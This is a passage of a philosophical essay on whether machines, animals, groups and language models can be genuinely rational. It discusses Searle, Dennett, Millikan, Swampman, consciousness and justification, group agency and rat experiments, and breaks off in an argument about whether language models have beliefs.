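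Searle is right that the robot reply concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols, but the ignorance of the man handling the symbols matters less than Searle thinks. A brain cell doesn't know that its signals come from an eye, yet those signals help someone to see. If one symbol regularly arrives when a hamburger is in front of the robot's camera, and makes the robot reach for the hamburger, then the symbol is connected with hamburgers whatever the man knows.

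It would also be harder to read the robot's symbols as chess moves. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, argues that an interpretation is well grounded if it keeps making sense of a system's behaviour and of how the system fits its surroundings. A chess reading would soon produce illegal moves unless someone kept changing it to fit. So the choice of interpretation is less free than Searle suggests, though a reading that fits the symbols may still not be what they mean to the robot.

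### Ludwig and the tennis ball

Searle's dog Ludwig is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. Some cognitive scientists would say that he unconsciously follows a complicated rule. To follow it, he would have to work out the angle at which the ball will leave the wall, calculate its curved path from its speed and elasticity, allow for air resistance, and put his mouth in the ball's path.

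Searle agrees that the rule describes what Ludwig does, and that an engineer might program it into a robot dog. He denies that Ludwig follows it. A stone that falls from a cliff also fits a rule. In t seconds it falls a distance of

s = ½gt²,

where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Someone with a stopwatch can even use the stone as a calculator. If it takes 3 seconds to land, the cliff is ½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 metres high. But the person does the calculating, and the stone falls just as it would if nobody were watching.

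A rule guides behaviour, in Searle's sense, only if its content helps to cause the behaviour. When he drives in England, he follows the rule of keeping to the left. British cars have the steering wheel on the right, so his driving also fits the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line", but he isn't following that rule. If he drove a French car there, the two rules would conflict, and we could see which one he followed. Similarly, two explanations of the trained rats' behaviour gave the same predictions until an experimenter changed the circumstances.

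On Searle's account, Ludwig is trying to catch the ball. He sees roughly where it will be and jumps there. His neurons and muscles explain how he manages that, not any further, hidden reasoning. Searle compares this with Darwin's explanation of why fish have shapes that suit them to water. Their genes give them those shapes, and fish with such shapes survive better, without anyone having to aim at survival. Similarly, when you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The reflex fits a sensible rule because animals that see a steady image tend to survive, but nothing in it follows the rule. Searle calls this "apparent rationality". Ludwig differs from the reflex because he is a conscious agent who is trying to do something.

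The philosopher Martin Davies disagrees about the reflex. He thinks we can credit a system with unconscious knowledge of a rule if its internal states represent the relevant quantities, here the speeds of the head and the eyes, and if a single mechanism explains all the responses that fit the rule. Searle asks what makes those states represent speeds rather than just vary with them. If they represent speeds because scientists interpret them that way, the representation plays no part in causing the movement. If they represent speeds because something in the brain reads them, we have explained one intelligent agent by putting a smaller one inside it. Dennett thinks scientists can solve this problem by dividing the work among simpler and simpler mechanisms, until none of them needs to understand anything. Searle thinks this can't work because even the simplest symbols need someone to treat them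 as symbols.

Searle is less convincing when he explains how he knows that Ludwig is different. In 1980 he gave two reasons for ascribing intentional states to dogs: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and they are made of similar stuff to us. The first is a reason to take Dennett's intentional stance, and might apply equally to a robot dog. The second is some evidence that dogs have whatever gives us minds, but it doesn't tell us what that is. Searle also claims that a state with its own content must at least be capable of becoming conscious. That would give him a clearer distinction, but it needs its own defence.

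### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett rejects the distinction between our meaning and that of machines. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine enters a state we can call Q. As long as the machine is in the United States, Q means "this is a quarter". If a worthless metal disc also produces Q, the machine has made a mistake.

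Suppose the owner ships the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as quarters, and vending machines respond to both in the same way. The machine is now used to accept quarter-balboas, so Q means "this is a quarter-balboa", and Q is an error when an American quarter produces it. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what Q means and what counts as an error depend on what people use the machine for.

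Searle can agree, since he thinks machines have only derived intentionality. But Dennett says the same about people. Imagine that someone takes Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Jones sees one and thinks "horse". His thought could be a false one about horses or a true one about schmorses. Believers in intrinsic intentionality think there must be a fact about which of the two he has in mind, or else he has neither in mind. Dennett thinks that, as with the machine, there is no deeper fact beyond what makes the best sense of his situation. He also compares a shopping list on paper with one in your head. If the marks on the paper have only derived meaning, he says, so does whatever stores the list in your brain.

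Dennett argues that our meaning is derived from natural selection, which built our bodies to preserve our genes. He illustrates this with another story. You want to see the 25th century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot that can carry you around, find energy and avoid danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. However clever these become, Searle would have to say that their meaning comes from you. Dennett argues that we are in the robot's position. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical when, in his view, the biology behind it was not even controversial. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* calls Dennett's strategy surprising because he grants that computers have only derived intentionality and then argues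 that the same is true of people.

The difficulty is that genes don't want anything. If their "interests" are only as-if, like a lawn's thirst, then Dennett has derived our meaning from something that has none. He acknowledged that this looks embarrassing, but answered that natural selection produces ingenious designs without a designer, for reasons that nobody had in mind, as with the leaping gazelles.

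Even if we accept this answer, the argument relies on confusing where meaning comes from with what it depends on now. French words would mean nothing if no one had ever used or understood them, and Q changed its meaning when the machine's users changed. The woman with the umbrella may owe her capacity for belief to natural selection, but her belief about rain doesn't need her genes to interpret it. Similarly, a child's eye colour is her own even though she gets it from her parents. So Dennett's story doesn't show that our rationality belongs to something else. However, it does raise a problem for anyone who dismisses machines because people made them, since the robot might also have purposes of its own after 200 years, with its owner asleep and its builders dead.

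Endicott objects that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three senses: fixed by a thing's lower-level properties, definable in certain terms, and real rather than derived or as-if. A meaning could be real and independent of any interpreter without being fixed by what is currently inside the agent's head.

### Meaning as biological function

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She starts from what she calls proper functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

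Millikan explains meaning in a similar way. In a standard example, a small dark object moves past a frog and sets off a signal in its brain, and the frog snaps at the object. Roughly, the signal means that there is food, for these reasons:

1. Part of the frog uses the signal to control its tongue.
2. That part has the function of getting food into its stomach.
3. In the past it succeeded, and so helped frogs to survive, when there was food where the signal led the tongue.

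The frog also snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it. The signal is then false, because the condition that explains its past success doesn't hold.

This account allows for mistakes without needing an interpreter. Correlation alone can't, because the frog's signal correlates even better with small dark moving things than with food, so its response to the pellet wouldn't count as an error. The account also gives a better reason than Searle's for treating Ludwig differently from the falling stone, since Ludwig's ways of tracking balls presumably have functions and the stone has none.

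However, a state can have this sort of meaning and still fall far short of a belief. The state that changes the colour of the scarlet gilia's flowers might have it, and Dretske required learning partly to exclude such plants. Millikan can say that a belief needs a more complicated function, perhaps one that involves combining with other states in inference. Biological function would then explain how an agent's states come to mean something, but the agent would have to meet a further condition to be rational.

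### Swampman

Davidson described the hardest case for such theories in 1987. Lightning destroys a man in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, leaves the swamp, goes to the man's house and greets his friends. If Swampman had any beliefs, we would say that he took an umbrella because he believed it was going to rain.

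Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of his parts has a history of success. On Millikan's theory, this means that none of his parts has a function, none of his states means anything, and he is as arational as a stone. Most people find this very hard to accept, since he could answer any question about his reasons as well as the man he duplicates could.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. Her theory is meant to explain what beliefs are in the actual world, as chemistry explains what gold is, and not to cover everything we might call a belief in a fantastic story. Something could look and feel like gold without being gold. This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific theory, but the comparison is imperfect. Chemists distinguish fool's gold from gold because the two differ inside, whereas Swampman has the same inner structure as the man he replaced. A forged banknote is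 a better comparison, because even a perfect copy isn't money if it has the wrong history.

A defender can add that Swampman would soon acquire functions by learning from his successes and failures. On this account, however, he would become rational only some time after leaving the swamp, even though he might have reasoned just as well on the first evening.

Davidson thought that Swampman had no thoughts. His reason is strongest for thoughts about particular things. Swampman can't recognise the man's friends, because he has never met them, and it is doubtful whether he refers to the Anna his double knew when he says "Anna". But we could accept this and still think that he can reason. If he thinks "if it rains, I will get wet" and "it is raining", he seems to have a reason to conclude that he will get wet, even if his thoughts about Anna are empty.

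Like Swampman, Block's machine that came into existence by cosmic accident has no history, but people who deny that the machine is intelligent usually think that Swampman is. Their judgments seem to depend on how the two work now, not on how they came about. Searle's theory fits this pattern, because an exact copy of a brain would have the same causal powers as the original. Millikan's doesn't, because it makes meaning depend on the past, though not on interpreters.

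### Rationality without content

All these philosophers assume that a rational agent needs states with content, but they disagree about how states get it. Rolla, in *Reconceiving Rationality*, denies the assumption. He works within enactivism, the view that thinking grows out of an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Radical enactivists hold that the most basic perception and action involve no content, that is, no states that could be accurate or inaccurate.

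Rolla therefore separates rationality from reasoning, which requires content. To act rationally, an organism need only deal skilfully with its environment by coordinating its abilities to suit the circumstances. His example is an overheated mammal near a pool. It is rational for the animal to get in if the water is cool, and to look for shade if the water is boiling. An animal that can cool itself in both situations is more rational than one that can do so in only one, whether or not it represents anything.

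This could make nearly everything rational, so Rolla adds a condition about agency. A Roomba robot vacuum responds flexibly to walls and furniture, but it isn't an agent because engineers set the norms it follows. A living thing has a standard of its own because it continually produces and maintains itself, and some encounters keep it going while others threaten it. To be an agent, it must also be able to regulate those encounters and improve its situation. The condition helps with the earlier puzzle of why a foraging animal should count as rational when its stomach doesn't, because the animal maintains itself as a whole and the stomach only contributes to that. But white blood cells also maintain themselves and pursue bacteria, so the condition may still count too many things as rational.

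Rolla admits that his account is liberal, since it makes even a snail slightly rational. A snail can cope with a few changes in its surroundings, while people can cope with vastly more. To show that rationality and reasoning are separable, he cites a study of two groups of fishermen in Wisconsin. Menominee fishermen tended to sort fish by habitat, and European-American fishermen by physical form, so they drew different conclusions about which fish would catch the same disease. Both groups caught adult fish by the same methods, and Rolla sees no sign that one was better at it. The study shows that people who reason differently about fish can be equally good at catching them, but not that fishing involves no mental content, since both groups presumably had beliefs about where the fish were.

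His standard also has trouble with people who knowingly risk their lives. Rolla says that a maximally rational organism would avoid its own destruction in all possible circumstances. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child may shorten her life, but that doesn't make her less rational than a colleague who stays outside. Rolla could answer that people also live by social norms, which her action serves. But then we need to know what she thought she had reason to do, and that is hard to describe without appealing to mental content.

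If Rolla is right, a system's rationality depends on whether its norms are its own. Searle's distinction wouldn't settle whether the Chinese room is rational, because a system whose symbols had no meaning of their own could understand nothing and still be rational. The room would not be rational for the same reason as the Roomba, because other people decide what counts as a correct answer and nothing goes badly for the room if it gets one wrong. Dennett's capsule robot would be harder to classify. Its builder gave it its purpose, but over four centuries it might have to repair itself and revise its own ways of staying safe.

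Rolla's account is plausible as a theory of what makes an organism an agent, but less plausible as a full theory of rationality, because it leaves out much of what people criticise one another for. Without content, an agent's states can't contradict each other or go against the evidence. A snail that crawls towards salt does badly by its own standard, but it doesn't make the kind of mistake Tom made when he believed that he was Superman.

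## Whether genuine rationality requires consciousness

Tom could be wrong about being Superman only because he had a belief about it. Some philosophers think he also had to be conscious, or at least capable of consciousness, and that a being with no conscious experience could not have rational beliefs.

A philosophical zombie copy of the woman with the umbrella would be physically identical to her but would not consciously experience grey clouds or raindrops. The zombie would still check the forecast, pick up an umbrella and, if you asked why, say that she wants to stay dry. If rationality requires experience, the zombie is neither rational nor irrational, like the café awning.

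"Conscious" has a second meaning, which can make this requirement look more obvious than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* explains that Block calls a state access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A rational agent plausibly needs access to at least some of its reasons. But the zombie's brain makes information available just as the woman's does, so an argument for the requirement has to show that rationality also requires something the zombie lacks.

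### Rabbits and rabbit parts

One argument is that only experience can make a thought definitely about one thing and not another:

1. An agent is rational only if its thoughts have definite contents.
2. The physical facts about its brain, behaviour and surroundings never make those contents definite.
3. Experience does.
4. So an agent without experience is not rational.

The usual support for premise 2 comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* uses this to show that it is hard to explain a thought's content by what causes it, because whenever a rabbit causes a thought, undetached rabbit parts are present too.

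The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a second example, from Saul Kripke. Suppose a boy has never added a number as large as 57. His use of "plus" fits both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the same answers for smaller numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Asked for 57 plus 68, the boy would presumably say 125, the answer addition gives, rather than 5. That doesn't prove he meant addition all along, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add.

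Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend premise 3 by asking readers to pay attention to their own thinking. They say that there is something it is like to think that rabbits have tails, and that thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts would be a different experience. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about relatives who visit or about having to visit them. The words sound the same, but hearing them each way feels different. The experience doesn't always depend on words. Someone working in a garage while talking about philosophy may reach for a tool in a cabinet, consciously thinking that it is there without saying so to herself.

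Critics reply that mental images explain these differences. On one reading you may picture relatives on your sofa, and on the other you may picture yourself on theirs. When the philosopher Robert Wilson tested himself by thinking to himself that George Bush was president, he noticed sounds and images from a televised speech. After a break he had the same thought and noticed nothing distinctive. Defenders can say that many different experiences may give a thought the same content, but this doesn't help if the second thought came with no relevant experience. People who introspect carefully report different things, so premise 3 rests on weak evidence.

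Premise 2 implies that experience is something over and above the physical facts, since on this premise the physical facts leave a thought's content open and experience settles it. Someone who thinks that experience is itself a physical process can't accept this. She has to say that the physical facts that make up experience do settle content, and then explain why no other physical facts could.

Premise 1 may also be too strong. Suppose we reinterpret every thought about rabbits as a thought about undetached rabbit parts, and adjust the interpretation of other thoughts to match. "Rabbits have tails, and this is a rabbit, so this has a tail" is still a good inference. Such changes preserve coherence, so an agent could be structurally rational even if nothing settled which interpretation was correct. The boy's case is harder to dismiss, because whether 125 is the right answer or a slip depends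 on which operation he meant.

Even if experience gives thoughts their contents, it doesn't follow that only experience could. Horgan and Tienson imagine a being whose experiences are exactly like yours, perhaps a brain in a vat. When you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the brain, and in both cases the experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. This is a good argument that experience is enough for some content. But their thesis is only that experience alone determines one kind of content, which is common in human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the theory as covering all actual states with content, and notes that it can allow for merely possible states whose content has nothing to do with experience.

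Uriah Kriegel's version of phenomenal intentionality, the general view that content comes from experience, even allows unconscious states to get their content from someone else's experience. On his view, such a state has whatever content a perfectly rational and well-informed interpreter would attribute to it, and the interpreter's experiences are the source of that content. If that account applied to a zombie, her states could have content, but only derived content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can therefore say that experience is one source of content, and perhaps the main one in people, but they need a further argument to show that every rational agent must have experiences.

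### Could it become conscious?

Nobody thinks about all her beliefs at once, and someone in dreamless sleep isn't thinking about any of them. Searle accounts for this by saying that an unconscious state can have content of its own only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle, and his argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Any state with content represents its object in some particular way.
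2. While a state is unconscious, it consists only of processes in the brain.
3. Brain processes alone do not determine a particular way of representing something.
4. Only a link to a possible conscious thought could make up for this.
5. So an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious.

Premise 1 seems plausible because Lois Lane can believe that Superman is in the room without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of a "way of representing" already assumes consciousness. Without that assumption, a card index with separate entries for Superman and Clark Kent also represents one man in two ways.

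Millikan and Dretske would object to premise 2. They think that what a brain state represents depends partly on its history, and it keeps that history while its owner is asleep.

Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, attacks premise 3. The premise could mean that a description of the brain doesn't logically imply how a state represents its object. That may be true, but the brain might still cause the state to represent it that way, just as Searle thinks brains cause conscious thoughts. Or it could mean that brain processes can't cause a state to represent things in a particular way. If that applies to all brain processes, it rules out conscious thoughts too, which Searle doesn't want. If it applies only to unconscious ones, Searle has assumed what he set out to prove.

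Ludwig also suspects that Searle holds premise 4 because he has not thought of the alternatives. Ludwig still accepts the connection principle, but he thinks a better argument for it would start by asking what makes an unconscious state belong to one person and not another.

The word "could" in Searle's principle is also a problem. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no reading of it makes the principle both plausible and strong enough to threaten cognitive science. Searle wants to count a desire as mental even if repression or an injury keeps someone from noticing it, but not a rule in a dog's brain for calculating a tennis ball's path. If an obstacle can keep a real desire out of consciousness, a cognitive scientist can say that an obstacle also hides the rule. Searle needs to explain why the desire could become conscious without the obstacle but the rule could not, and he can't do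 so by saying that only the desire has content. A link to consciousness would explain how a sleeper's beliefs get their content, but he hasn't excluded other explanations.

### Blindsight

The philosopher Declan Smithies, in his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), connects experience directly with reasons for belief. His case can be put like this:

1. A belief about one's surroundings is substantively rational only if one has justification for it.
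2. Perception provides justification only by way of experience.
3. Memory and reasoning can pass justification on, but they can't create it from nothing.
4. So a being without experience has no substantively rational beliefs about its surroundings.

Smithies supports premise 2 with blindsight. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess, they can often tell whether a line there is horizontal or vertical. Suppose a patient guesses that the line is vertical. Smithies thinks the patient has no justification for believing it, however accurate his guesses are, unless he has learned about his track record. Someone who sees the line has justification straight away, and the obvious difference is that she has a visual experience.

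But blindsight also differs from normal sight in giving patients very little information, and they usually need prompting to use it. Block therefore imagined a patient with "superblindsight", who has trained himself to guess without prompting. The correct thought that there is a vertical line on his left just comes to him, but he still has no visual experience of the line. Some philosophers think his belief is no better than a lucky hunch. Others, called reliabilists, think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer experiences anything.

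Superblindsight is a better test, but we can't conclude much about the zombie from it. The patient remembers normal sight, so a visual belief that comes without an experience should seem odd to him, and he has some reason to distrust it. All the zombie's beliefs come without experience, and they have always been reliable. We could accept Smithies's judgment about the patient and still think the zombie has good reason to take her umbrella.

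Premises 1 and 3 are also open to challenge. Broome, who uses "rational" only for coherence, would say that someone can be rational without the justification that premise 1 requires. Against premise 3, some philosophers hold that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, as the answers in a crossword do. Neither objection refutes Smithies, but on either view a zombie with coherent beliefs would be rational in at least one sense.

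Adam Pautz draws an even stronger conclusion, that the zombie has no beliefs at all. He thinks a person's experiences, together with their causal roles, determine what it is rational for her to believe, which in turn helps determine what she does believe. *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* presents this account as an alternative both to theories based on tracking the environment and to the usual theories of phenomenal intentionality. The account avoids the dispute over what it feels like to think about rabbits, because it relies on sensory experience instead. But it can't persuade a reliabilist, who rejects its starting point.

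A physicalist can decline to judge the zombie case, because if experience is a physical process, an exact physical copy of a conscious woman must also be conscious, and zombies are impossible. Smithies has a stronger case with people, whose experiences do seem to give them reasons. But this is better evidence that experience can justify belief than that only experience can.

### The gap between reasons and action

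Searle has a separate argument about action. You may have excellent reasons to write a letter and still have to make yourself write it. He calls the space between an agent's reasons and what she does "the gap", and treats it as a test of rational behaviour:

1. An action is rational only if the agent's beliefs and desires did not already settle that she would do it.
2. Only a conscious agent can face a choice that her beliefs and desires leave open.
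3. So only a conscious agent can act rationally.

Searle supports premise 1 by contrasting ordinary choices with those of an addict whose craving leaves him no alternative. Unlike the addict, a driver who follows the rule of keeping to the left will steer around a pothole, because the rule doesn't force her to stay in her lane. Searle thinks the gap also explains weakness of will. The man who returned the branch to the park could judge that it wasn't worth the trouble and go back anyway, because his judgment didn't settle what he would do.

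In *Rationality in Action*, a review of Searle's book of the same name, Bortolotti objects that feeling free doesn't show that our beliefs and desires are insufficient to cause our actions. We have many beliefs and desires, and when we feel that we could have done otherwise, we may only be noticing that a different combination might have moved us. Even the feeling of choosing which desire to act on might come from a further desire about our desires. Bortolotti admits that this account risks a regress, but she is right that Searle needs to rule the account out.

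In Searle, Smith and colleagues' *Rationality in action* (2001), a symposium on Searle's book, Leo Zaibert criticises Searle's treatment of the gap as obscure, particularly where it meets what Searle calls "recognitional rationality". Roughly, this is the rationality of recognising a fact for what it is. If you see a lorry speeding towards you, you should recognise that you are in danger, but you don't seem to have any choice about it. This is rationality without a gap, yet Searle treats actions that lack a gap as irrational. Searle can reply that recognising danger is not an action, and that the gap falls between recognising the danger and jumping. This reply works, but it limits his argument to action. Most beliefs are no more voluntary than recognising the danger, so they could be rational without a gap.

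Premise 2 is doubtful even for action. A machine's decisions could depend partly on a random physical process, so that its reasons never determined what it would do. Searle would say that this is mere chance, and that a rational choice also needs a conscious self to make it. But he has trouble explaining what the self adds. Bortolotti reports that he considers two possibilities. Either the gap exists only in conscious deliberation, while the neurons determine everything, or the neurons themselves leave the outcome open. If the first is true, the experience of choosing makes no difference to what anyone does. If the second is true, Searle has yet to say how an undetermined brain process differs from chance. He can fairly say that we can't deliberate without treating our choice as open, but that is a claim about how choosing seems to us.

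### Beliefs without experience

Many philosophers reject the requirement because they are functionalists about belief. They think a state is a belief if it plays the right role, which is roughly to arise from evidence, combine with other beliefs in inference and, together with desires, lead to action. On this view, the zombie believes that it will rain because her brain states play the same roles as the woman's, but Block's lookup-table machine doesn't believe anything because it has only stored conversations, with no separate states that could play these roles. A functionalist can therefore explain what is wrong with the machine without mentioning experience.

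The main objection to functionalism, similar to Searle's Chinese room argument, is that it is unclear why a state should be about anything just because it plays a certain role. Functionalists need to explain this, perhaps by appealing to biological functions, as Millikan does, or to learning, as Dretske does. But their opponents also need to explain why adding experience helps, and merely asserting that it does is not much better than asserting the same of a functional role.

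Everyday experience seems to support the functionalists. A friend asks, "Did you bring the book?" After a moment's confusion, you realise which book she means. The philosopher Charles Siewert uses this case to show that a thought can be conscious without words or images. It also shows how little of the reasoning behind the thought is conscious. You presumably drew on what you knew about your friend and your last conversation, but you experienced only the result.

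However, an unconscious influence isn't always an inference. In a study of a wine shop, playing music from one country made customers more likely to choose that country's wine, and almost none of them realised the music had affected them. The music wasn't a reason to buy the wine, so its effect looks like association.

Sums are a better test, because the answer follows from the numbers. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues showed three-number sums, such as 9 − 3 − 4, to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, a method that can keep a picture out of awareness for a second or more. People then read a visible number aloud. After a hidden subtraction, they were slightly faster when the visible number was the answer, here 2. Few people know such answers by heart, so the researchers concluded that the participants had worked them out unconsciously. They did not find the same effect for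 addition in that experiment.

Later work has made this conclusion doubtful. Andrew Karpinski and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment and found at best partial support. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data in 2018 and found generally weak evidence for the effect and no support for a difference between subtraction and addition. The psychologist David Shanks pointed out that researchers in such studies often exclude anyone who does better than chance on a test of whether they saw the hidden items, but someone who glimpsed a few of them can still score at chance through bad luck. Some of the remaining participants may therefore not have been completely unaware.

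Reverberi's experiment with hidden sentences had a similar aim but used a simpler inference, and association could explain its result. So everyday experience gives good evidence that unconscious processes produce sensible conclusions, but experiments give only weak evidence that people can reason through several steps without any awareness of the premises.

Even a perfect replication might not persuade everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of phenomenal intentionality think we have experiences we are unaware of. They could say that the participants experienced the hidden sum but couldn't report it. They may be right, but then we would have no obvious way to tell whether any reasoning was unconscious.

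### Three judges and a contract

Groups provide a different kind of counterexample. A court or a company can have aims, hold views and revise them in response to evidence, although most people doubt that it has experiences beyond those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Their best-known example is a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges vote as follows:

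| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three views contradict the law that every judge accepts. This conflict isn't rare. If each judge answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9%, would produce it.

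To be consistent, the court needs a rule that sometimes departs from the majority. It could vote only on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from them, which would make the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. Or it could vote only on liability, which would find the defendant not liable. The court's view therefore depends on its procedure as well as the votes in the table. List and Pettit also proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all voters alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of views for every combination of consistent votes.

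A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the law sets three conditions for liability, and each of three judges thinks a different one is unmet. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a court that reasons from the conditions finds the defendant liable, although no judge does. If the court later applies that ruling consistently to similar cases, the court's view best explains its decisions.

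List and Pettit's court example is a good argument that a group's rationality isn't simply the sum of its members', but it is less clear that this rationality is intrinsic. The court's rulings have meaning because judges and citizens understand them, so Searle could say that the court's views have only derived content. The judges who do all the reading and voting are also conscious. List and Pettit can conclude that an agent can meet standards of rationality without having experiences of its own, at least if derived content is enough. Their example doesn't show that rational agents could exist in a world without experience.

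### Rats, sugar and a staircase

Some psychologists think that experience plays a particular role in rational action. Dickinson got the idea on holiday in Sicily, where he tried watermelon from a market for the first time and found that it quenched his thirst. That evening he was sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later, he was thirsty again and went back to the market for more. He discovered that watermelon now disgusted him only when he tasted it. His body had linked the illness to the new food, but he had gone on planning as if watermelon were good.

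Hurley's rats behaved in much the same way. They kept pressing a lever for sugar that had been paired with nausea until they had tasted the sugar again. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson measured this effect in 1991. In a final test, when the lever produced nothing, rats with an aversion to sugar pressed it 62 times if they had tasted sugar again since their illness and 130 times if they had not. Rats that became ill too late to acquire an aversion pressed it 120 and 132 times, respectively.

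Dickinson and Balleine suggest that the rats had to feel disgusted by the sugar before they could take into account how bad it was when deciding what to do. On their view, consciousness connects an animal's knowledge of what its actions produce with its feelings about the results. If so, experience is part of how animals come to act for reasons.

In *Can Rats Reason?*, Savanah is not convinced that the rats were reasoning. Savanah counts only conscious inference as rationality, reviews five lines of research on rats and finds insufficient evidence of it in any of them. In this experiment, rats with an aversion went to the food dispenser less often than the others even if they hadn't tasted the sugar again (53 visits, against 110 and 148), which suggests that they associated the dispenser with illness. Savanah would also expect an animal to stop pressing the lever once it had worked out that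 pressing was pointless, but the rats that had tasted the sugar again didn't stop. To explain why they pressed less, Savanah proposes that animals can perceive what an object offers them, such as food or poison, without having concepts of these things.

The objection about the remaining presses is weak, since a person might also press a lever a few times to see what it now produced. A bigger problem for Dickinson and Balleine is that their results show only that the rats had to taste the sugar again, not that they had to feel anything. An unconscious signal that lowered the sugar's value when the rats tasted it would have had the same effect.

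Savanah raises similar doubts about an experiment in which rats seemed to know when they were unsure. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to press one lever after a short tone and another after a long one. A right answer earned six pellets and a wrong one earned none, but on some trials the rats could decline the test and get three. They declined more often when the tone was of medium length, which made it hard to classify. A pure guess would also earn three pellets on average, so declining only made the reward certain. Savanah suggests that the rats never firmly linked these tones with either lever, and simply learned to link them with the smaller reward. If so, they may have recognised a third kind of tone rather than their own uncertainty.

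To get better evidence, Savanah proposes the Staircase Test. Rats learn to push two blocks, one twice as tall as the other, and to climb onto the shorter one. They also learn to use a ramp to reach food on a platform three times as high as the shorter block. The experimenter then removes the ramp and places the blocks far apart. To reach the food, a rat must push both blocks under the platform in the right order and climb them like stairs, which nobody has trained it to do. Savanah would accept a single success as proof of reasoning, but predicts that no rat will ever succeed.

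If a rat built the staircase, that would be strong evidence that it could plan. To conclude that the rat was conscious, we would also have to accept Savanah's view that reasoning requires concepts and that any creature with concepts is aware of itself. The staircase task can't test that view, because a zombie copy of the rat, physically identical but not conscious, would build the staircase too.

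## Whether language models have beliefs that can be rational

Someone planning an outdoor wedding tells a language model that rain is forecast, and the model suggests hiring a marquee. The advice is sensible whether or not the model has any conscious experience. But on most accounts, the model itself is rational only if something inside it amounts to a belief about the rain.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) distinguishes two notions of rationality. On the deflationary notion, which is close to apparent rationality, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, however it manages this. A model that gives good advice easily satisfies this notion. On the representational notion, which is a version of intrinsic rationality, the system's behaviour must also result in the proper way from internal states that represent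 the world, such as beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something also believes it. They reply that we can learn things from an object that knows nothing, as when a walker learns from tracks in the snow which animals passed in the night.

### The octopus and the Othello board

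Some critics doubt that a language model's states represent the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, while a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then the other describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't understand her, because it has never connected the words to things on land. They think a model that learns only from text is in the same position.

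Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Their main example of a model doing something similar is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

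A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity to indicate a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit that board, which is good evidence that the model represents the board. Later work suggests that it does so using many local rules rather than a single procedure, and the weather is much more complicated than Othello. But the experiment refutes the claim that a system can't represent anything beyond the text it learned from.

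### Truth as the standard for belief

A state can represent something without being a belief. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your imagining isn't defective just because you aren't one. If you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

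Hofweber and colleagues use this to argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard for a model's internal states depends on what its training was meant to achieve.
3. Training on text alone is meant only to make the model predict that text.
4. So truth is not the standard for any of the model's states, and none of them is a belief.

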